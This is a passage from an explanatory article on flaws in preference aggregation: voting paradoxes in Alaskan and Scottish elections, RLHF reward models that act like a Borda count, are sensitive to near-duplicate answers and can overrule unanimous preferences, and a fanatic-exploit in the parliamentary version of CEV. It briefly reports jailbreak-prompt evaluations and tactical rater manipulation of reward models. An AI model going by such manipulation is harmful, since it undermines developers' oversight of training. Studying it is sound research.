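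| 6,000 people who ranked Palin, Begich, Peltola stay at home | 53,810; 52,973; 75,799 | Palin | Begich beats Peltola, 81,859 to 79,451 |

Graham-Squire and McCune call this the first documented no-show paradox in an American ranked-choice election. Publication also let others check the work. Two other analysts independently found most of the same results at about the same time, and *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) confirms from the ballot records that Begich was the Condorcet winner.

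Complete ballots show that Peltola would have lost if 6,000 of Palin's voters had switched to her. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) points out that the reverse may have happened during the campaign. If a debate or an advertisement moved enough voters from Peltola to Palin, Peltola may have won because she lost them. The ballots can't show whether this happened, because they record only what voters thought at the end.

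Published ballots can also lead to changes in voting rules. After the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, local activists studied the ballots and found that the winner could have lost by gaining votes. In the controversy that followed, the city replaced instant runoff with plurality voting and a separate runoff. Miller remarks that the new system has the same problem, but that it is harder to detect.

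### Winning both halves and losing the whole

Another Alaskan election that year shows how much a frequency can depend on the definition of a flaw. In State Senate District E, Cathy Giessel beat Roger Holland and Roselynn Cacy. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, divided the ballots into two groups so that Holland wins in each:

| | First choices for Giessel, Holland, Cacy | Drops out | Final count |
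|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2,939; 2,689; 2,618 | Cacy | Holland beats Giessel, 3,107 to 2,939 |
| Group 2 | 2,714; 2,846; 2,903 | Giessel | Holland beats Cacy, 5,057 to 2,903 |
| All ballots | 5,653; 5,535; 5,521 | Cacy | Giessel beats Holland, 7,883 to 5,953 |

The reinforcement paradox occurs when a candidate wins in each of two groups of voters but loses when their ballots are combined. McCune and Wilson conclude that instant runoff is highly susceptible to it in three-candidate elections, whereas Plassmann and Tideman found it in only 0.02 per cent of large ones. The results differ because the tests were different. Plassmann and Tideman generated two elections at random, merged them, and checked whether a candidate who had won both then lost. McCune and Wilson checked whether any division of the ballots, however contrived, would produce the paradox. The 0.02 per cent figure is a better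 guide to how often the results in two real districts would differ from their combined result. Even when the paradox does not occur, the possibility of it means officials cannot find the winner by adding up results from each polling place, and have to bring all the ballots or their data together.

### What 1,079 Scottish elections added

Scotland has elected its local councils by the single transferable vote since 2007. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, collected the ballots from 1,079 elections, of which 1,049 filled more than one seat. They could not obtain the 2007 ballots, and data for many by-elections was unavailable because some councils counted them by hand. They found at least one failure in 62 elections, and some elections had several:

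| Failure | Elections |
|---|---|
| A winner would have lost after moving up on some ballots | 23 |
| A loser would have won after moving down on some ballots | 17 |
| A loser would have won if some voters who preferred that candidate to a winner had stayed at home | 39 |
| A loser would have won if there had been fewer seats | 9 |

The last of these resembles the Alabama paradox, with a candidate in place of a state. Each failure affected roughly 1 to 4 per cent of elections. Earlier work on American instant-runoff elections that went to a second round found similar rates, with 2.2 per cent for winners who could lose by gaining support and 0.5 per cent for the no-show paradox. The count of nine in the bottom row is exact, because a program can check every smaller number of seats. The other three totals could be slightly too low, because nobody knows a complete test for those failures when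 there are several seats. McCune and Graham-Squire ran their programs for several weeks and also checked the counts by hand, so they think they missed few cases, if any.

Ireland has used the system since 1921, but nobody had documented such failures in a real multi-seat election before. The Scottish ballots were the first large collection anyone had searched for them.

The search also unexpectedly showed that, with several seats, a no-show paradox can occur even if the order in which candidates are eliminated or elected stays the same. In every known single-seat case, the failure changes the order in which candidates drop out, so one of the programs looked for ballot changes that would alter the order of elimination or election. It missed several no-show paradoxes that a cruder program found by changing or removing ballots in batches.

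In 18 elections the researchers found the no-show paradox but none of the other failures, a combination nobody had seen in a real election. In one Shetland ward in 2017, a candidate needed 299 votes to win one of four seats. Campbell had 299 first choices and was elected immediately. Elected candidates receive no further transfers, so Campbell got none of the surplus votes from two other winners, and Westlake narrowly beat Valente to the last seat. One of Campbell's supporters had ranked Valente second and Westlake last. If that person had stayed at home, Campbell would have had 298 votes and received some of the surplus, and Valente would have beaten Westlake by 270.34 votes to 270.22.

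This was a new way for a known flaw to arise. Simulations and ballot searches have mostly measured flaws that somebody had already described, because a program tests only for what its author specifies. The simulation of the German reform bills, for example, missed the no-show paradox because the analysts held turnout fixed. Seaton's tables are the main exception, though they were repeated calculations rather than random simulations. Seaton found a flaw without having an axiom to test, because anyone can see that something is wrong when enlarging the house makes a state lose a seat.

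### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a flaw affects one profile in a million. The chance that none of 100,000 independent random profiles shows it is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.905, so a simulation of that size has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw. A 95 per cent chance would require about three million profiles.

When a search finds no failures, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If *n* random runs produce no failures, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such searches. McCune and Graham-Squire cite a study from shortly before the Alaskan case that found no instances of the no-show paradox in 135 American instant-runoff elections. Even if those elections were a random sample, the true rate could have been as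 high as 3/135, or 2.2 per cent.

This limit applies only to the kind of profile that the researcher sampled. Plassmann and Tideman's 16 million simulated three-candidate elections included no failures of monotonicity under Dodgson's rule, which would put the rate below about one in five million. Yet Fishburn's example with 43 voters and four candidates shows that the rule is not monotonic. The failure cannot occur with three candidates, so no number of three-candidate elections would have revealed it. Nanson's own method also showed no monotonicity failures in the simulation, but it too can fail with four candidates.

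The limit does not protect against people who can choose the profile. A campaign that knows roughly how others will vote can look for a change that helps its candidate, even if that situation would be rare in a random sample. Tideman nominated Charlotte for class treasurer after working out that an extra candidate would change the result of that election, so it did not matter how often one would change the result of a typical election.

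## What flaws were found in the way AI models learn from many people's preferences?

Companies that train language models also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which goes back to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and five co-authors. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model therefore combines people's preferences, as a voting rule does, and it has some of the same flaws.

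### From comparisons to a score

A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most reward models rest on an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer *y* has a score *r*(*y*), and a rater chooses *y* over *z* with probability

e^*r*(*y*) / (e^*r*(*y*) + e^*r*(*z*)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time.

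Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. Each comparison adds a penalty, or loss, of

log(1 + e^−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser))).

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the winner is one point ahead, and 1.31 if it is one point behind. The best scores are those with the smallest total loss.

This formula does not depend on who made each choice. If 60 of 100 raters prefer *y* to *z*, the data look the same as if one indecisive rater had compared the two answers 100 times and picked *y* 60 times. As Halpern and colleagues point out, merging people's differing preferences in this way treats disagreement as noise around a judgement that everyone shares. That may be reasonable when raters check a sum, but not when they disagree about politics or religion.

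### Borda's points again

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this procedure ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. Their result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that there are enough comparisons to reveal the true shares, and that each answer can have any score.

If the current scores predict fewer wins for an answer than it actually had, raising its score would reduce the total loss. So at the best scores, every answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the answers with the most actual wins get the highest scores. An answer's total number of wins against all its rivals is its Borda score.

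For example, suppose three people rank three answers *a*, *b*, *c*, and two people rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The Borda scores are 6 for *a*, 7 for *b* and 2 for *c*. Answer *b* comes first, although *a* beats each of its rivals by 3 to 2. If each person compares every pair once, the best Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.24 for *a*, 1.55 for *b* and 0 for *c*, which give these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
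|---|---|---|
| *a* beats *b* | 60% | 42% |
| *a* beats *c* | 60% | 78% |
| *b* beats *c* | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can reproduce all three results. The best scores get each answer's total right because their errors cancel out. They overstate how well *a* does against *c* and understate how well it does against *b*, which reverses the majority's choice between *a* and *b*.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the developer wants. Everyone ranks *b* first or second, while two people rank *a* last, so *b* is a good compromise. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour compromises. But a developer who expects the scores to follow majority opinion will be wrong about what the model has learned.

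Developers can change the voting rule without realising it. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first take a majority vote on each pair of answers and discard the size of the majority as noise. A model trained on the results ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, *a* then comes first instead of *b*.

The Borda count also has a long-known weakness to tactical voting. If two of the three people who like *a* best pretend to prefer *c* to *b*, *b* drops to 5 points and *a* wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters could influence a model this way.

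Their proof came six years after the 2017 paper, but the mathematics was older than RLHF. The rule that predicted wins must equal actual wins appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players. Halpern and colleagues credit Lowell Bruce Anderson and three co-authors with stating the link to the Borda count in 2009, so the people who developed RLHF could have looked up which voting rule they were using.

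### What a comparison leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a problem that would remain even if the majority's preferences were identified accurately. In their example, a company trains an assistant to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Most users benefit slightly, but the poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

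Comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how much they care. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) construct two populations that produce the same data. Roughly, everyone in the first population mildly prefers *b* and picks it two-thirds of the time. In the second, half the people prefer *a* equally mildly, while the other half prefer *b* so strongly that they almost always pick it. In both populations *b* wins two-thirds of the comparisons, but the average benefit of choosing *b* is far greater in the second. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two populations.

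Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose learning a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when people disagree about the answer. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without labelling which were which for the reward model. They then compared scores for pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25.1 per cent of cases. One version of their method, which judged replies by the low end of the range, did so in 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

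The gain came from caution about disputed answers, since the same version came out at 32.1 per cent, worse than the ordinary model, when it used the average of the range. The method would probably still mark down the advice about Pell Grants, because the low end of the range reflects the students who find it mildly annoying.

### Near-duplicate answers

Procaccia and colleagues show that standard reward models share the Borda count's sensitivity to clones, using a population in which 40 per cent of people favour *a*, then *b*, then *c*. Another 30 per cent favour *c*, *a*, *b*, and the remaining 30 per cent favour *b*, *c*, *a*. People sometimes choose the answer they like less, so the shares are less extreme than the rankings alone would suggest:

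| Answer | Beats *a* | Beats *b* | Beats *c* | Total | Total with a copy of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| *b* | 0.36 | – | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| *c* | 0.55 | 0.36 | – | 0.91 | 1.41 |

At first *a* has the highest total. Adding a copy of *c* gives *b* another 0.64 and *a* only another 0.45, so *b* overtakes *a*, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Language models produce clones without anyone having to nominate them, as somebody must in an election, because a model usually writes the answers that raters compare. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model asked the same question many times tends to give a few basic answers in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer depends on the model's tendencies and how developers filter its output, but it affects the scores as if it were evidence of what people want. Developers can find and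 merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to handle.

Procaccia and colleagues tested this with descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original dataset, the reward model gave its highest average score to descriptions focused on romance. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions focused on art scored highest.

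Their remedy is to weight each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. If the space is a square with answers at three corners, the two at opposite corners each get a weight of 0.375, and the one between them gets 0.25. If a fourth answer appears right beside one of the opposite two, the weights of those two neighbours add up to about 0.42, and the other two weights barely change. Each comparison counts in proportion to the weights of both answers. With this weighting, the averages for the three topics in the Paris test stayed roughly the same with or without the duplicates.

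Procaccia and colleagues prove that under the weighted method, a copy's effect can be made as small as one likes by making the copy close enough to the original. The proof assumes that people feel almost the same about any two answers that are close together, so someone has to choose a measure of closeness that makes this true. A measure based on wording could fail, because adding the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while hardly changing its wording. The theory also requires many comparisons of each pair, but in practice raters may see a given answer only once. The method is still a weighted Borda count, so it can put *b* ahead of *a* in the five-person example.

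The flaw was known shortly before 2025. Procaccia and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Wanqiao Xu and co-authors on the problems duplicates cause, mainly when raters choose among three answers at once. They also cite a 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and others, who pointed out that RLHF relies on the Borda count, which is sensitive to clones.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimous preferences, but a real reward model can lose even this property. It has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text and cannot set each answer's score independently.

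Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which a reward model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features, using the same weights for all answers. They proved that such a model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. This holds for any loss that is strictly convex, or that is convex and never falls as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the preferred answer's, provided that some difference in scores gives a lower loss than a tie. The Bradley–Terry loss and most common alternatives meet these conditions. The proof gives the reward model every rater's complete ranking, and each ranking fits some weighted sum of the features, so the failure does not come from missing data or confused raters.

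Their construction uses three answers and a near-copy of each. It works, for instance, with two features and three raters. Two raters judge an answer by adding its features together, and the third prefers answers whose first feature is low:

| Answer | Features | Score for two raters | Score for the third | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| *b* | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
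| *c* | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of *c* | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

The table leaves out the near-copies of *a* and *b*, which each have a first feature 0.01 lower than the original's. All three raters prefer the near-copy of *c* to *c*, but the reward model ranks *c* higher.

Almost all the loss comes from the large differences between *a*, *b* and *c*, on which the raters disagree by two to one. The scores that fit this dispute best are evenly spaced, with *a* at the top and *c* at the bottom, and the first feature alone can produce them. Training therefore gives the first feature a weight of about 0.46 and the second only about 0.02. The near-copy of *c* is slightly lower on the first feature, so it scores below *c*. Giving the second feature more weight would correct this but fit the larger dispute less well, and the unanimous preference is too slight to make up for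 that.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof itself gives an incorrect value for one set of weights. The theorem still holds because a different value works.

Replacing weighted sums with a more flexible reward model is not enough to prevent this error. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that it can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of its parameters. For polynomials, the counterexamples need more answers as the degree rises, so a more flexible reward model may avoid the error on a given set of answers but will still make it on some larger set.

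### Repairs for unanimity

Ge and colleagues first tried training on the majority's choice in each pair. The learned ranking then matches the majority's whenever the majority's preferences form a ranking that the features can express. But they proved that if scores are weighted sums, no rule that uses only which side has the majority can always respect unanimity, because such a rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a narrow majority. A 2025 proposal by Xiao and co-authors also uses majorities and satisfies both requirements, but only if each answer can have any score.

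The rule that Ge and colleagues recommend fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the answer that wins the most majority contests, provided some set of weights can produce the ranking so far without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule respects unanimity and majority rankings, and it is monotonic. It can be slow, since the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of answers. It can also fail to return a ranking if no set of weights respects all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues exclude that case by assuming every rater's own ranking fits the features.

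Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They let each answer's score differ from the weighted sum by a small correction, and find the smallest total correction that satisfies both requirements. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method discards some of them but keeps all the unanimous ones. This works for any set of preferences, but new answers have no corrections, so only the weighted sum can be used to train the language model. Their final method therefore also adds a penalty for each comparison the weighted sum gets wrong, which makes errors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

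Hollender and Kraiczy propose keeping the usual loss and changing the data. In the example, the differences between *a*, *b* and *c* were much larger than the difference that everyone agreed on. If the two answers in every comparison differ by the same amount, and these differences point evenly in every direction in the space of features, a weighted sum respects unanimity under some further assumptions, even for answers outside the dataset. The learned ranking can still contradict the majority. Developers would also need much tighter control over which answers raters compare, and real data could only approximate the even spread that the proof requires.

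### Doing without a single score

Another approach uses no scores. It sets how often the model gives each answer, so that no other mix of answers would win more than half of its comparisons against the model's mix. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. In 2025, Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and three co-authors proposed it as a goal for AI training. An earlier method, Nash learning from human feedback, aimed at the same result.

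If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it, so in the five-person example the model would always answer *a*. In the clone example, the population has a majority cycle, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, and the lottery gives *a* and *c* about 42 per cent each and *b* about 15 per cent. If an exact copy of *c* were added, the two would split *c*'s 42 per cent and the probabilities of *a* and *b* would not change.

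The lottery also has the best possible guarantee of average satisfaction among rules that use one comparison per rater. Halpern and colleagues report this 2025 result by Gölz and co-authors, who compared the average satisfaction a rule produces in the worst case with what it could have produced using information about how much everyone cared. The gap grows as raters become more consistent, because a rater who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. For very consistent raters, the usual method's worst case is at least twice as bad as the lottery's.

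In return, a developer has to accept that the model may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Training is also more complicated because the model has to compete against versions of itself. The protection covers only exact copies. A paraphrase can still shift the lottery, however close it is to the original, and most of the clones that language models produce are paraphrases.

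### How often does this happen?

The best evidence comes from Nasipuri and colleagues, who used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. The data cover 2,710 cases in which five people ranked four statements. In each trial the researchers took 500 of these cases and fitted weighted sums of 768 features:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
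|---|---|---|
| Usual Bradley–Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Final method of Nasipuri and colleagues | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Both methods used the same features, so the features cannot be the main reason for the errors in the first row. But the researchers counted errors on the same rankings they had used to fit the weights. With 768 weights and 2,000 statements, a method designed to minimise these errors may do much worse on new statements. The reward models were also simpler than the ones companies use, which usually adjust the features as well as the weights.

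Nobody has published a comparable figure for clones. Procaccia and colleagues say that their Paris test does not measure how common the problem is, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably not fall so neatly into three groups.

Some of these flaws may well do little harm. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that unanimity becomes unlikely when there are many raters, and Halpern and colleagues agree that it will be rare in practice. In the known examples where a unanimous preference is overruled, the two answers are also almost identical, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. In the example with three raters, each loses 0.01 on a scale where the other answers are whole points apart.

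These arguments are weaker than they look. Unanimity was not rare in the Habermas data, because each case had only five people. The usual method's overall error rate was 17.51 per cent, which implies that roughly a quarter of the preferences tested were unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy add that the "voters" need not be people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, written principles guide the comparisons, and a developer might require only that answers be helpful, honest and harmless. An answer that is better on all three should score higher, and unanimity is more likely with three principles than with a crowd of raters.

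Small errors in scores can also grow. Developers use the scores to train the language model to favour high-scoring answers while staying close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. If one answer scores 0.1 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 1.1 when β is 1, but by about 150 when β is 50.

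Ordinary differences of opinion are enough to make the Borda count's result differ from the majority's preference, so none of the arguments about unanimity applies to this problem. The 22.71 per cent in the table is too high to dismiss, though some of it may come from the restriction to weighted sums.

### Old axioms, new method

All of these flaws came to light when people applied existing results about voting to a method that its designers had treated as statistics:

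| Finding about reward models | Earlier work it drew on | First known notice | Years after 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can contradict majority preferences | Condorcet, 1785 | 2020 | 3 |
| Rank answers by Borda count | Anderson and co-authors, 2009 | 2023 | 6 |
| Are sensitive to near-duplicates | Tideman, 1987 | 2023 | 6 |
| Can overrule a unanimous preference | Arrow, 1951 | 2024 | 7 |

The first entry is a paper by Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia. According to Ge and colleagues, it showed that scores of this type can contradict the majority if raters compare some pairs more often than others. Peters had worked on the computer proof of Moulin's theorem, and Procaccia later co-wrote the papers on clones and unanimity. They already studied voting, so they knew which questions to ask.

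Someone who treats disagreement among raters as noise will test a reward model by how well it predicts their choices, and has no reason to check whether adding a paraphrase of one answer would change which answer wins. Ordinary use would not reveal the problem either, because a chatbot's users see only the answers it gives after training on one set of data.

Once researchers began to treat RLHF as voting, the findings came quickly. Ge and colleagues counted nine other papers linking RLHF to social choice that appeared while they were working on theirs, from September 2023 to May 2024.

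## How was the flaw in the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition found?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an alignment target based on the choices people would make if they were wiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed it in 2004. A later, parliamentary version combined people's wishes using a bargaining rule. In 2023, Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rule gives great power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt everybody else.

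### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, even though he asked for it, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. A superintelligent AI would similarly extrapolate from everyone's present wishes to what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act on the wishes they turned out to share.

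Extrapolated people might still disagree, so CEV needs an aggregation rule. Yudkowsky sketched one but gave no formula. In his sketch, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, and it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Under a rule like that, a few people who wanted to harm the rest would meet overwhelming opposition. But later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that the first version of the system might not include these principles.

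### A parliament of theories

A more definite rule came from work on a different problem, how to act when you are unsure which ethical theory is right. In the blog post *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggests imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. Someone who assigns a 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total happiness they produce, would have 90 egoist delegates and 10 utilitarian ones. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. In this case the person might give some income to reducing the risk of human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

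The delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The false belief keeps a bare majority from ignoring everyone else. Because no lottery is held, the person never has to act on a fringe option that won by chance.

If the delegates can't agree on a deal, each votes for its own favourite option and expects the lottery to choose one of these favourites. This fallback is called the random-dictator baseline, because it is as if one randomly picked delegate decided everything.

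In 2016 Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference page written mainly by Yudkowsky, mentioned Bostrom's parliament as a way to combine people's extrapolated wishes, with delegates standing for people instead of theories. The aim was to protect minorities with strong preferences, so that a small group that cared intensely about animals, for example, could spend its influence on preventing cruelty to them. The page did not mention the lottery until a note was added in 2023, so before then readers had to go back to Bostrom's post to learn about it.

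Newberry and Ord gave the first formal account of the parliament, again for ethical theories, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They count the lottery as a strength because it gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority until the lottery "contains no ballots they would strongly want to avoid being drawn". Cederborg's objection two years later relies on the same incentive.

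### One delegate in a thousand

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. To see what happens, suppose that 1,000 people have one delegate each. Of these people, 999 want the same outcome, which each of them values at 1. The last is a fanatic who wants the AI to inflict the worst harm it can devise on the others, who each value that at −1,000,000. An outcome they consider neither good nor bad is worth 0. If there is no deal, each of the 999 expects

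(999/1,000) × 1 + (1/1,000) × (−1,000,000) = −999.001.

Their delegates will therefore prefer any lesser harm worth more than about −999. The fanatic's delegate may prefer it too, since a guaranteed lesser harm can be better by the fanatic's values than a one-in-1,000 chance of the worst. If so, all the delegates vote for the lesser harm, and the AI inflicts it.

The 999 accept a harm to avoid a lottery that nobody was going to hold. They gain nothing from the deal, because the parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes. Without the deal, their favourite outcome would have won by 999 votes to 1.

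Telling the delegates the truth would remove this incentive, but Cederborg notes that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. A real lottery would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of the worst harm.

The fanatic's power comes from how much the others dread what the fanatic wants. This table changes only that:

| Value to the others of what the odd one out wants | Their fallback | Most they would give up to avoid it |
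|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| −1,000 | −0.001 | 1.001 |
| −1,000,000 | −999.001 | 1,000.001 |
| −1,000,000,000 | −999,999.001 | 1,000,000.001 |

Someone who only wants a different outcome can extract almost nothing, while a fanatic who wants a harm a thousand times worse than another fanatic does can extract about a thousand times as much as the other.

A ban on threats would not help, because Cederborg's fanatic is not bluffing and would vote for the worst harm even if nobody else could respond. Bostrom had said in a comment that the delegates should not engage in blackmail, though he had no full definition of it.

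### How much harm would they accept?

Whether a deal is possible depends on the fanatic's attitude to risk. Suppose the fanatic's satisfaction is proportional to the harm, so that the worst harm is worth 1,000,000 to the fanatic. A one-in-1,000 chance of it is then worth 1,000. The fanatic will insist on a harm greater than 1,000, but the other 999 people will accept a harm of at most 999, so the talks fail and those 999 people get their favourite outcome. Cederborg avoids this case by assuming that the fanatics would trade a small chance of the worst punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

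Suppose instead that the fanatic's satisfaction is the square root of the harm. The worst harm is worth 1,000 to the fanatic and a one-in-1,000 chance of it is worth 1, so the fanatic will settle for any harm above 1. Both sides now prefer any harm between 1 and 999 to the lottery.

Where they end up depends on how they split the gain. The Nash solution, the standard one in bargaining theory, multiplies together what each party gains over the fallback and picks the deal with the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The results are very different:

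| Way of splitting the gain | Harm to each of the 999 |
|---|---|
| The 999 get all of it | 1 |
| Nash, counting 1,000 separate delegates | 1.9 |
| Nash, counting the 999 as a single party | 345 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, on either count | 389 |
| The fanatic gets all of it | 999 |

The original model does not specify which row applies, but the 999 do worse than 0 in every row. If the worst harm were a thousand times greater, every figure would rise about a thousandfold.

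The choice of fallback matters even more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave it open because no fact settles what would happen if ethical theories failed to agree. Their candidates include the random-dictator baseline, giving each party the worst outcome it could face, and doing nothing. The second would raise the 345 in the table to about 333,000. If doing nothing is worth 0 to the 999, they will refuse every harm. A do-nothing fallback can therefore avoid the flaw, but it has problems of its own.

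The number of fanatics also matters. With one fanatic among eight billion people, the others' fallback drops below 0 only if the worst harm is more than about eight billion times as bad as their favourite outcome is good. Cederborg thinks a clever enough AI could always think of a harm that bad. That may be true of the harm, but if there is a limit to how much people would sacrifice to avoid even the worst outcome, a small enough group of fanatics has little power.

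Extrapolation might also leave no fanatics. In Yudkowsky's essay, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but would be horrified by that wish if he became the person he hopes to be, so the AI would not count it as part of his volition. Cederborg's argument applies only if some people would still want to punish others after extrapolation. Nobody knows whether anyone would, and it would be rash to design a rule that is safe only if no one does.

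### Why the rule seemed safer for ethical theories

In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry for dinner. She is 40 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that pigs also matter but clams don't, 20 per cent that eating pork is forbidden, and 10 per cent that all animals matter. She would enjoy the curry least, but her parliament would probably choose it, because some delegates strongly object to each of the other dishes and nobody strongly objects to curry. The delegates who care about clams get what they want, and Kira eats a slightly duller meal.

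The same bargaining could go wrong here too, because a theory that required something horrifying would gain influence as the other theories' delegates made concessions to prevent it. But Kira can exclude such a theory by giving it no credence, whereas CEV gives every living person a say, partly so that nobody has a reason to fight over who controls the AI. Kira's options are also limited to what one person can do. And a bad compromise can't make an ethical theory suffer, but a person whose delegate accepts one has to live with the result.

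Newberry and Ord argue that their parliament resists fanaticism because a theory cannot gain influence just by treating more decisions as having high stakes. This is true of the stakes as the theory itself sees them, but it doesn't cover a delegate whose wishes create high stakes for everyone else. That case is easy to overlook when the delegates are theories disagreeing about what one person should do, and much easier to imagine when they are people, some of whom hate each other.

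### Seven years, fourteen years or seventeen

The detection lag depends on the starting date:

| Starting point | Year | Years until 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom first suggests the parliament, according to Newberry and Ord | 2006 | 17 |
| Bostrom publishes it, with the lottery | 2009 | 14 |
| Arbital applies it to CEV | 2016 | 7 |
| Newberry and Ord publish a formal account | 2021 | 2 |

The flaw in the bargaining rule went unnoticed for over a decade, but the parliamentary version of CEV had existed as an alignment target for humanity for only seven years when the flaw was found.

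Few people had examined the rule closely in that time. A saved copy of Bostrom's post shows 71 comments. In 2014 members of the forum LessWrong tried to turn the model into mathematics in a discussion called *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. As late as September 2019, someone asked on another forum whether any thorough discussion of moral parliaments existed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper had appeared the month before, and Newberry and Ord's report followed in 2021. All of this work was mainly about ethical theories.

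The 2014 discussion came close to the flaw. Yudkowsky had worried that delegates might make threats, and one participant saw that the other delegates would then be desperate to buy the threatening delegates' votes. But both treated threats as a tactic, which a rule against blackmail might prevent. Another participant described workshops that had considered an AI governed by a parliament of value systems. Some of the value systems might vote to build a new AI that left the others out, and the people at the workshops could not solve this problem.

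Participants also suggested the lottery as the natural fallback and tried it on an example in which two theories, with 90 and 10 per cent of the credence, could reach any satisfaction levels *x* and *y* between 0 and 1 as long as *x*² + *y*² was at most 1. According to the discussion, the smaller theory would get 0.28 if bargaining started from the lottery, and 0.16 if it started from zero and the larger theory had nine times the weight. The second figure should be about 0.32, so the smaller theory does better when bargaining starts from zero. Correcting this error would not have revealed the flaw, because no outcome in the example was disastrous for either theory.

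Cederborg found the flaw by reading the rule adversarially, asking what the worst kind of participant would do under it. This took no new mathematics, only a short calculation once somebody knew what to calculate, as with the no-show paradox in Nanson's 12 ballots.

### Was the flaw repaired?

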